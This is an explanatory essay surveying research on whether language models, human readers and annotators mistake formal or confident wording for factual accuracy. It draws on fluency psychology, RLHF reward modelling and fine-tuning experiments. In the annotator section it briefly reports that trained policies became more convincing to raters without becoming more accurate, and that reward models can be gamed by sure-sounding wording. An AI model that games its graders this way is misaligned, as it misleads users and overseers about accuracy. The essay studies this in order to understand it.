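# Do language models mistake an authoritative register for factual accuracy?

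## What register is, and when it is evidence of truth

In linguistics, a register is the variety of language that suits a situation. A news report, a scientific paper and a forum post can carry the same facts in different vocabulary, grammar and tone. Unlike a dialect, which varies with the speaker, a register varies with how language is being used, and one person can use several registers. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) uses the definition of the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, who tie each register to the specific context in which the language is produced.

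An authoritative register is wording that sounds expert because it is formal, impersonal, technical, confident or encyclopedic, whether or not the content is right. Such wording often accompanies accurate text, since textbooks, encyclopedias and journals employ editors and reviewers, but anyone can imitate it. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read documents for people, grade one another's answers and write much new prose. If they believe claims because they sound expert, rewording a false claim can be enough to make them accept it. Testing whether they do this requires knowing which features make a sentence sound authoritative, and when it would be a mistake to believe the better-sounding sentence.

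### One false sentence in six wordings

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the same false statement appears in many linguistic forms. Five of the wordings below are theirs, and I added the encyclopedic one following the same approach.

| Strand | Wording | Effect on the content |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain) | The capital of France is London. | |
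| Formality | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | Practically none |
| Assertiveness | The capital of France is definitely London. | Same claim about France, with a claim to certainty |
| Hedging | The capital of France might be London. | A weaker claim |
| Encyclopedic tone | London (French: Londres) is the capital of France. | Same claim, with a true aside |
| Source cue | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | A second claim, about what the World Factbook contains |

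Only the formal version comes close to changing style alone. A hedge (a word or phrase that weakens a claim) can alter what a sentence asserts. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), a framework for revising academic papers, treats qualifiers such as "may" and "suggests" as potentially part of the claim. A source cue (a citation, credential or named authority) adds something that a reader could check separately. These categories also overlap. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) counts citing the original source as a kind of hedge because it shifts the burden to that source's author, so one footnote can lend a sentence authority and also distance the writer from it.

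Readers easily confuse assertiveness, or how certain a text sounds, with accuracy and with a model's internal certainty, the probability that the model assigns to its output. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) distinguish the three in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, judge the truth of political statements, and found only a weak relation between how assertive its explanations sounded and its internal certainty. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, similarly distinguishes the strength of a journal article's wording from the strength of its evidence.

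Scholarly prose is formal but also hedged, so "authoritative" cannot be a single scale. The linguist Greg Myers argued that an unhedged sentence in a research article is "probably not a statement of new knowledge" (quoted in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012). Thelwall used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to look for hedges in thousands of articles from eight journals. In most of the journals, nearly all articles contained some. The share was lower in an electronics journal and a mathematical one, perhaps because proofs don't need hedges.

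Whether scholars hedge *more* than other writers is less certain. Choi and colleagues labelled a small sample by hand and found uncertain wording in 20% of 75 sentences from scientific abstracts and 28% of 78 sentences from newspaper articles on the same subject, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using abstracts may have affected the result, since an abstract probably understates how tentative its paper is. In six of Thelwall's eight journals, the model rated the main claim as weakest in the discussion section. A typical discussion section is formal but tentative, so a reader who trusts formality will find it more credible than a reader who trusts confidence will. An experiment that varies formality and confidence together cannot show which of these readers a model resembles.

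### How models learn, and how they grade

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text from the tokens before it, and its parameters are adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. The text comes in every register. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorted one English web collection using labels from an automatic classifier, and counted roughly 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites, 404 billion of news and 314 billion of discussion forums. The prediction objective has no separate term for truth, so the model is trained to predict the false sentences in a collection in the same way as the true ones.

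The result continues documents; it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the example of a large pretrained model that had to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then ran on into scraps of web pages. Developers therefore train further, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number, r. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, by which the probability that answer a beats answer b is

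P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt. A high score therefore means that the answer would probably win against a lower-scoring one, not that it is true.

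The formula also doesn't record why an answer won. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the comparisons may teach the reward model about format but very little about fine differences in truthfulness. Accuracy, clarity and manner are all combined into one score, and training shifts the policy (the language model being trained) towards answers that score well.

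An LLM judge is an ordinary language model, with no special training in grading, that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for comparing or scoring them. Lambert reprints a widely used judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It lists six qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail). It includes instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but no warning about confident or formal wording.

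A model could thus confuse register with accuracy at three points: when it reads a text and decides what to believe, when it scores an answer, and when it writes one. A fault at one point does not imply a fault at the others. A policy might judge other people's claims well and still write with unjustified confidence because its reward model rewarded it for doing so.

The register a model writes in may also affect what it says. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no writing task. In a ranking of fifteen countries, the gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries varied across tasks by 1.9 places on matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", but by only 0.4 on democracy and life expectancy. Even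 so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made significantly different choices about life expectancy in six of the ten pairs of contexts, although the correct answer doesn't depend on the task. The tasks differed in audience and point of view as well as register, so register may not be the cause.

### When wording is evidence

Register can be a reasonable clue to whether a claim is true. People use it too, and a stranger's careful prose may be all they have to go on. How much an authoritative register should sway a reader depends on how much more common it is among true claims than among false ones.

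In an invented example, 60% of the true claims on a website and 20% of the false ones are worded formally. By Bayes' rule, formal wording multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 60/20, or 3. A claim that seemed as likely true as false before the reader noticed its wording goes from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A far-fetched claim with a starting probability of 2% goes from 1:49 to 3:49, which is still only about 6%. Informal wording multiplies the odds by 40/80, or one half, which lowers a 50% claim to 33%. A reader who gives every formal claim a probability of 75% applies the right factor but ignores how likely each claim was to begin with.

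The factor can also change over time. It was 3 because formal wording was rarer among false claims, and it stays at 3 only while something, such as effort or education, keeps it that rare. A free tool that makes prose formal could remove the difference. If half of the informal false claims go through the tool and true claims stay as they are, 60% of false claims are formal, the same share as among true ones. The factor is then 1, and formality carries no information about truth. The factor is also 1 if every writer uses the tool, because both shares reach 100%. If only the writers of false claims use it, the factor falls to 60/100, and formal wording becomes a mild reason for doubt.

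Economists call this pattern signalling. A signal separates good from bad as long as the good can send it more easily. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before LLMs came into wide use, an application closely tailored to the job indicated effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers valued tailoring, and a rise of one standard deviation in it improved the chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion and employers valued it much less. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks on a large online labour platform fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced, and that employers turned to work histories instead.

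In scientific papers written with LLM help, complex writing may even have become a sign of lower quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of the writing in preprints from three large archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of LLM help, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough measure of quality and a rougher one of truth, the method for detecting LLM use is imperfect, and the data end in June 2024. Complex prose could also have stopped being a good sign in LLM-assisted papers without those papers being worse overall. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers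 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that LLM help is not simply a marker of lower-quality work.

### A test for the mistake

To test whether a model mistakes register for accuracy, researchers can keep the content fixed, change the wording, and see whether the model's verdict (a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two answers) changes. They often use style-swapped pairs, which are either two texts with the same content in different wording, or a right and a wrong answer that have exchanged styles. Changes of formality suit the test best. Adding "might" or a citation also changes the content, so a model that then changes its verdict may have read the text correctly.

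If a model answers a question correctly without the added text, changing its answer because of that text is plainly an error. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to the claim that London is the capital of France. If formal wording is three times as common among true claims as among false ones, it raises that probability to about three in a million. To reach even odds, formal wording would have to be about a million times as common among true claims, and no register is that informative. Du and colleagues count only facts that a model gets right unprompted, so their test meets this condition. Even then, a user who asserts something odd may want the model to play along, so the question has to be clearly about the world and not about the user's premise.

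When a model lacks the information to judge a claim, as with an obscure drug interaction or a result published last week, it is harder to fault for letting the wording change its verdict. The experimenter chose the wording arbitrarily, but the model has no access to that fact. Raising the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 75% is exactly right if formal wording is three times as common among true claims as among false ones in the texts the model usually processes. The shift is a mistake when it is larger than the wording justifies (a jump from 50% to 95% would require a factor of 19), or when whoever chose the wording stood to gain from being believed. A reward model always faces this second problem, because the policy it scores can easily make any answer sound formal and sure, no matter how well such wording tracked accuracy in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

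## How people judge truth from fluency, confidence and formality

People make many of the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. If those people confuse good delivery with accuracy, the confusion enters the training data. Psychologists have studied how delivery affects belief since the 1970s. Confident, expert-sounding speech often wins trust. Repetition, rhyme and friendly chat often do too, while long words can make readers think less of a writer.

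### Legibility, repetition and rhyme

Psychologists define fluency as how easily a person processes a statement. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) varied fluency without changing the wording, by displaying statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background in colours that were easier or harder to read. A group of 229 undergraduates judged 32 such statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small (d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

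Repetition has a larger effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Belief in the statements repeated each time rose whether they were true or false, while belief in new statements stayed level. Other researchers have replicated this "illusory truth effect" many times, and a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put the difference between repeated and new statements at d = 0.49. Knowing the facts does not fully prevent the effect. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who showed on a separate test that they knew the right answer. The effect does not seem to extend to absurd statements, since Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition had no effect on statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

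Studies of rhyme are more relevant to register, because they change the wording of a statement while keeping its meaning. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) collected little-known rhyming aphorisms, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and wrote versions without the rhyme ("What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks"). Readers rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The difference largely disappeared when the experimenters told readers to separate an aphorism's claim from its poetic wording. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) found that people also rated rhyming advertising slogans as more trustworthy than slogans without rhyme.

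*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other sources of ease, including fonts, handwriting, sound quality and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported that listeners found trivia less believable when the speaker had a foreign accent, but Souza and Markman (2013) looked for the effect and did not find it. Ease also seems to matter more in contrast to something harder than on its own, which is why Wänke and Hansen (2015) titled their review *Relative Processing Fluency*. Annotators who compare two answers side by side see such a contrast every time.

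### A cue that people learn

People are more likely to believe a sentence that is easy to read, even though ease doesn't make it true. Christian Unkelbach, a psychologist, proposed in 2007 that people learn from experience to use ease as a cue, because in most of life statements that are easy to process are more often true than false.

If people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth, different experience should teach them the opposite. Unkelbach tested this with a training phase in which the easy-to-read statements were mostly false and the hard-to-read ones mostly true. Participants then judged new statements less likely to be true when they were easy to read. In a further experiment, participants trained on colour contrast also became suspicious of statements they had seen before. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) also trained people to associate fluency with falsehood, and found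 the usual link harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argued that relying on fluency can be justified if most of the statements a person encounters are true. Repetition, for example, can be informative when errors are scattered. Suppose 100 people tell a traveller which country Osorno is in. Sixty say Chile, and the other forty name twenty different countries, two people for each. The traveller hears the true statement 60 times and each false one twice, so the most familiar statement is the true one. If all forty had named the same wrong country, the true statement would still lead, but only by 60 to 40. Familiarity would mislead the traveller if a false statement were repeated more often than the true one. One hypothesis about language models is that they favour claims that are consistent across their training text,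 and it rests on a similar difference between consistent truths and scattered errors.

On Unkelbach's account, whether trusting fluency is a mistake depends on where a person learned to trust it and where they now rely on it. People needed feedback about which statements were false to learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. Annotators who never find out which AI answers were wrong lack that feedback, so they may keep trusting fluency even when it misleads them.

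### Confident witnesses and long words

Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978) prepared a witness's court testimony in two styles with the same substance. The "powerless" style had many hedges, hesitations, polite forms and intensifiers such as "very", along with a questioning intonation, and the "powerful" style had few of these. People who read or heard the powerful version generally found the witness more credible. Since intensifiers were part of the powerless style, a speaker who adds "definitely" to a statement may sound less sure than one who simply states the fact.

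Hedges don't always reduce trust. Jensen (2008) gave students news articles about cancer research with or without an account of the studies' limitations. The students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article attributed the limitations to the scientists who had done the research. Readers may expect caution from a scientist but certainty from an eyewitness, so a hedge that makes a scientist more credible could make an eyewitness less credible.

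The best-known demonstration of empty authority is also among the weakest as evidence. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor, introduced him as "Dr Myron L. Fox", and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in physician education. He spoke with warmth and humour, but the lecture was full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. Three audiences, totalling 55 educators and mental health professionals, gave it mostly favourable ratings on a questionnaire. The study included no dull lecturer or sound lecture for comparison, so it could not separate the effect of his manner from the politeness of his audience. The questionnaire also had no question about whether people had learned anything. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to new audiences and added that question. The viewers enjoyed the lecture but did not think they had learned from it, which suggests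 that people can like a performance without being taken in by its content.

Confidence can also make a speaker less credible once an error is exposed. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors evaluate two witnesses, one confident about everything and the other confident about the main point but unsure of a minor detail. At first the jurors found the fully confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about the minor detail, they found the unsure witness more credible, because that witness now looked like a good judge of their own memory. The jurors were rewarding calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a speaker is right, which they could do only because they had learned of the error.

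Later experiments by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) complicate this. People who had expressed confidence in words lost standing once others learned they had performed poorly. People who had expressed it through posture and tone mostly kept their advantage, except when their confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false. An authoritative register may work like tone of voice, because a writer can sound like an encyclopedia without explicitly claiming a certainty that an error would refute.

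The clearest evidence that formal wording can lower readers' opinion of an author comes from *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). In the first of five experiments, 71 undergraduates read excerpts from personal statements by applicants to graduate school, some unaltered and some with words replaced by their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The students were less inclined to admit applicants whose excerpts had the longer words. Clumsy substitutions could explain that result, so Oppenheimer next used two published translations of the same passage by Descartes. Readers thought the author less intelligent when they read the more complex translation. In another experiment, low printer toner made the text hard to read. Readers could see the cause of the difficulty and overcorrected for it, rating the author as more intelligent than readers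 of a clear copy did.

Oppenheimer's readers judged applicants and authors, not whether particular claims were true, so his results do not directly contradict the idea that formal wording makes claims more believable. But they show that formality and fluency can conflict. An authoritative register often uses rare words and long sentences, which are harder to process, so readers who rely on ease of reading would trust it less.

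How much technical wording persuades readers also depends on their own expertise. Eriksson (2012) gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts and added an irrelevant sentence containing an equation to one of them. Readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences rated the research as better when its abstract included the equation, but readers from mathematics, science and technology did not.

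### People reading AI answers

Language models produce fluent text on almost any subject, and their users often lack the knowledge to check it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the wording alone. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models, all old now, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, a figure the participants never saw.

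With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. This could be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues had picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, probably well below what users were used to. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing different explanations of the same answers. The models wrote explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. Participants trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They were also more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right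 answers from wrong ones, so expressed certainty is a sensible cue when the speaker is calibrated.

An authoritative presentation is not necessarily the most persuasive. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received the same information as a static encyclopedia page, a chatbot answer that gradually appeared on the screen, or speech from a voice assistant. Half of the topics contained factual errors or contradictions. In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from faulty information better with the encyclopedia page than with the voice assistant. They also did better with the page than with the chatbot answer, but this difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Removing the names Wikipedia,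 ChatGPT and Alexa for some participants in that experiment made no difference, so the products' reputations do not explain the results.

Ease of processing doesn't explain the higher credibility ratings either. Participants found the voice assistant the hardest of the three to understand, yet rated it more credible than the encyclopedia. Both conversational versions stood out for social presence, the sense of dealing with an intelligent being, averaging between 3.3 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.5 for the encyclopedia. However, participants only watched or listened, and real conversation might strengthen the effect or give people more chances to notice errors.

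*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found an even clearer advantage for the less formal formats. The researchers divided 405 people in Poland into three groups. Each group read four matched texts, two true and two false, as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Participants rated the texts' credibility from 1 to 5.

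| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format hardly affected trust in true information, but trust in false information rose by about 0.4 of a standard deviation with the chatbot format and about 0.75 with the forum. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had predicted that the chatbot would be more credible than the article overall, but it was not significantly so. Frequent users of language models trusted the chatbot texts about as much as other people did. The study used only two false claims, so the results may depend on the topics. The formats also differed in ways other than conversational style. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had a username that suggested health expertise, a source cue that could account for some of the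 forum's lead.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar describe a preregistered 2026 experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The chatbot gave them false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Participants trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the way the conversational style weakened people's belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to Liao in a Penn State University news report (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

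The same experiment tested ways to make people more doubtful. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had neither. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half clicked when it was optional, according to McVerry. People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, but the results fit the experiments on witnesses, where confidence no longer swayed people once they had information about accuracy.

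Outside the laboratory, wording may matter less than the reader's characteristics. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, and classified the answers by tone, formality, authority cues and other features. The main predictors of how credible people found what they read were personal characteristics such as their acceptance of the scientific consensus, their age and their familiarity with ChatGPT. Among the answers' features, a positive tone and richness of meaning were associated with higher credibility. Wang did not assign the wording at random, so these are correlations, and different users may have prompted different kinds of answer.

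### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators, unlike ordinary users, have a duty to check accuracy, and their judgements go into the data used to train and evaluate models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether assertive wording affects annotators. They used models that are now dated, namely Cohere's Command 6B and 52B, MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers under hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use complex, technical language and to use short, simple words.

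Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the answers. Since the style instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the task.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers (% of answers) | Found by the researchers (% of answers) | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
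|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57% |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 24% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers had roughly twice the error rate of the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported a rate less than a third as high. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive answers were the most accurate, when they were about the least accurate. The cautious answers were probably better partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why the researchers found a lower error rate in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported a higher one. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, but a modest bias could hardly produce a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

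Confident wording misled annotators in this experiment, but technical wording had no comparable effect. The instruction to use long words and technical terms "as if you are an expert" did not significantly change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in those answers than in the simple ones. The experiment did not fully separate the two styles, because annotators also tended to perceive complex answers as more assertive.

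People misjudge factual accuracy partly because their general impression of an answer affects how they judge its particular qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Being off topic does not make an answer less factual, and the instructions asked annotators to judge factuality regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these answers as containing more factual errors. A good first impression may likewise make an answer seem more factual.

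Accuracy has even less influence on the overall judgements that make up most preference data. In a first study of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score overall quality, then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the study of style, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The preference for assertiveness may be partly justified, since better answers may give a writer more to be assertive about, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Either way, a reward model can predict such scores better by rewarding assertive wording, and in later experiments, trained policies became more convincing to human raters without becoming more accurate.

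## How training could link register to truth

A language model could learn to associate register with truth during pretraining, before any annotator compares its answers. If newspapers and scientific reports contradict the rest of the pretraining text less often than novels and social media posts do, a model that learns this pattern will predict text better. Testing this directly would require pretraining several large models. Most researchers have instead fine-tuned existing models, continuing their training on a small set of documents that the researchers control.

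### Two biographies of the same person

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people so that no model could already know about them. To compare two styles, the researchers gave each person two sets of facts that disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote five biographies from one set in one style and five from the other set in the other. In a newspaper version, for example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel version began "Once upon a time" and had her born in Paris in 1803.

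The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on all the biographies together. To find out which version it had learned, they filled short test sentences with one version of a fact or the other, and checked which sentence the model considered more probable. The preference score for style A over style B is

Pr(A, B) = (test pairs in which version A is more probable) / (all test pairs).

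A score of 50% means no preference. The score measures how often a style wins, so a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

| Comparison | Score with plain test sentences | Score with novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
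| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | – |

Both formal styles beat both informal ones, but neither formal style beat the other. The effect was moderate, since the novel's version still won 36% of the time against the newspaper's.

The right-hand column is a control that uses test sentences in the style of a novel. Plain test sentences may resemble newspaper prose more than a novel, which could have given the newspaper version an unfair advantage. If so, the novel-style sentences should have favoured the novel's facts, but the averages hardly changed. Scores for particular facts did change. The newspaper's score against the novel fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for majors, so the choice of test sentence matters even if its effects happened to cancel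 out on average.

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with size in Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in their number of parameters, and reached 77.3% in the version with 6.9 billion. Two Chinese models, fine-tuned on Chinese translations, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. All these models are now old and small. If the trend with size continued, current models would have a stronger preference, but one model family from 2023 is weak evidence for that.

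These results don't yet show register overriding the model's knowledge. The model had no other information about Olivia Hamilton, and a newspaper is a better source for a birthplace than a novel. It also may not have given less weight to the novels because of their style. In a further experiment without conflicting facts, Li and colleagues found that the model learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles and eventually answered more questions correctly. Perhaps a date is harder to learn when storytelling surrounds it.

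### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. On this account, a model detects which features predict that a text will agree with other data, and learns more from new texts that have those features. Agreement usually accompanies truth because errors tend to differ from one another, as in the example of the traveller asking about Osorno. But the model learns from the agreement, whether or not the majority is right.

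To test this, the researchers needed a feature with no history in pretraining. They made up two groups of newspaper names, A and B, and began biographies with "According to" and one of the names. The invented people also fell into two sets:

- For people in the evidence set, the model saw one biography from an A newspaper, a conflicting one from a B newspaper, and several with no named source. Of these unsourced biographies, m agreed with A and n agreed with B.
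- For people in the test set, it saw only the two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

The model could infer which biography of a test person was right only from how often each group of newspapers had agreed with the unsourced biographies of other people. When m and n were equal, the preference score was close to 50%. The more often group A had agreed relative to the other group, the more the model favoured A's claims about the test people. The same happened when both groups' biographies cited a single "Global News" and differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000, so the model could use a feature more abstract than a particular name.

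The researchers repeated the experiment with newspaper and novel styles in place of the made-up sources. Balanced evidence removed the preference for newspapers, and evidence that favoured novels by 9 to 1 reversed it. Ease of learning can't explain the reversal, because the novels were no easier to learn from than before. Unkelbach similarly reversed people's trust in easy-to-read statements.

These results show that agreement can create or reverse a preference during fine-tuning, but not that it created the original preference during pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would take an experiment on the pretraining data, which they lacked the resources to run.

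### Learning which sources to learn from

A year earlier, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had obtained a similar result with meaningless cues in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about each alias, such as what xyz did for a living (queen). Definitions with one tag always matched these answers, while those with another tag never did.

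The researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this material, then trained it on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters.

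One variation comes close to the mistake at issue. The researchers weakened the link between tag and truth, so that the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time. The training data included questions and answers that contradicted the reliable tag's false definitions, but the model still absorbed those definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, so the source's record outweighed direct evidence about the particular claim.

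When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages of training. The effect may therefore have as much to do with discounting a bad source as with favouring a good one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the parameter adjustments for reliably tagged definitions aligned more closely with the adjustments for the matching answers, so training on such a definition would also improve the answers. They don't know what causes this alignment. They also tried to identify which tag had come with an alias's definition from the model's activations as it processed a question about that alias. They could not do so when the definitions were in the usual order, so the model probably does not look up a source's reputation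 when it answers. The tag seems to have had its effect earlier, when the model learned the definition.

### A persona shared by truthful sources

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offer an account in which register could also matter when a model answers. They wanted to explain why researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even though pretraining text has no labels for truth. They hypothesize that truthful sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, share features, possibly including formality, and that a model can group these sources into a "truthful persona". In their account, the model infers from a prompt what kind of source would have produced it, then continues the text as that source would.

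Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations) predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was about 65%, which is better than chance. Because the model had not yet produced an answer, the probe must have relied on something in the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest this was the question's style or a false assumption within it, and only the style would be related to register.

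Fine-tuning gave larger effects. After training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%. Training on untruthful answers lowered that to 10%. An automated grader produced these figures, and human graders found the same pattern. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Alpaca may have learned that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

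For a cleaner test, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others hardly ever did. In the other version, each agent used the true meanings for a different mixture of operators. The model then had to predict how an agent would use an operator that had never appeared with that agent in training. The model extended an agent's truthfulness to the new operator only when the data contained a group of consistently truthful agents.

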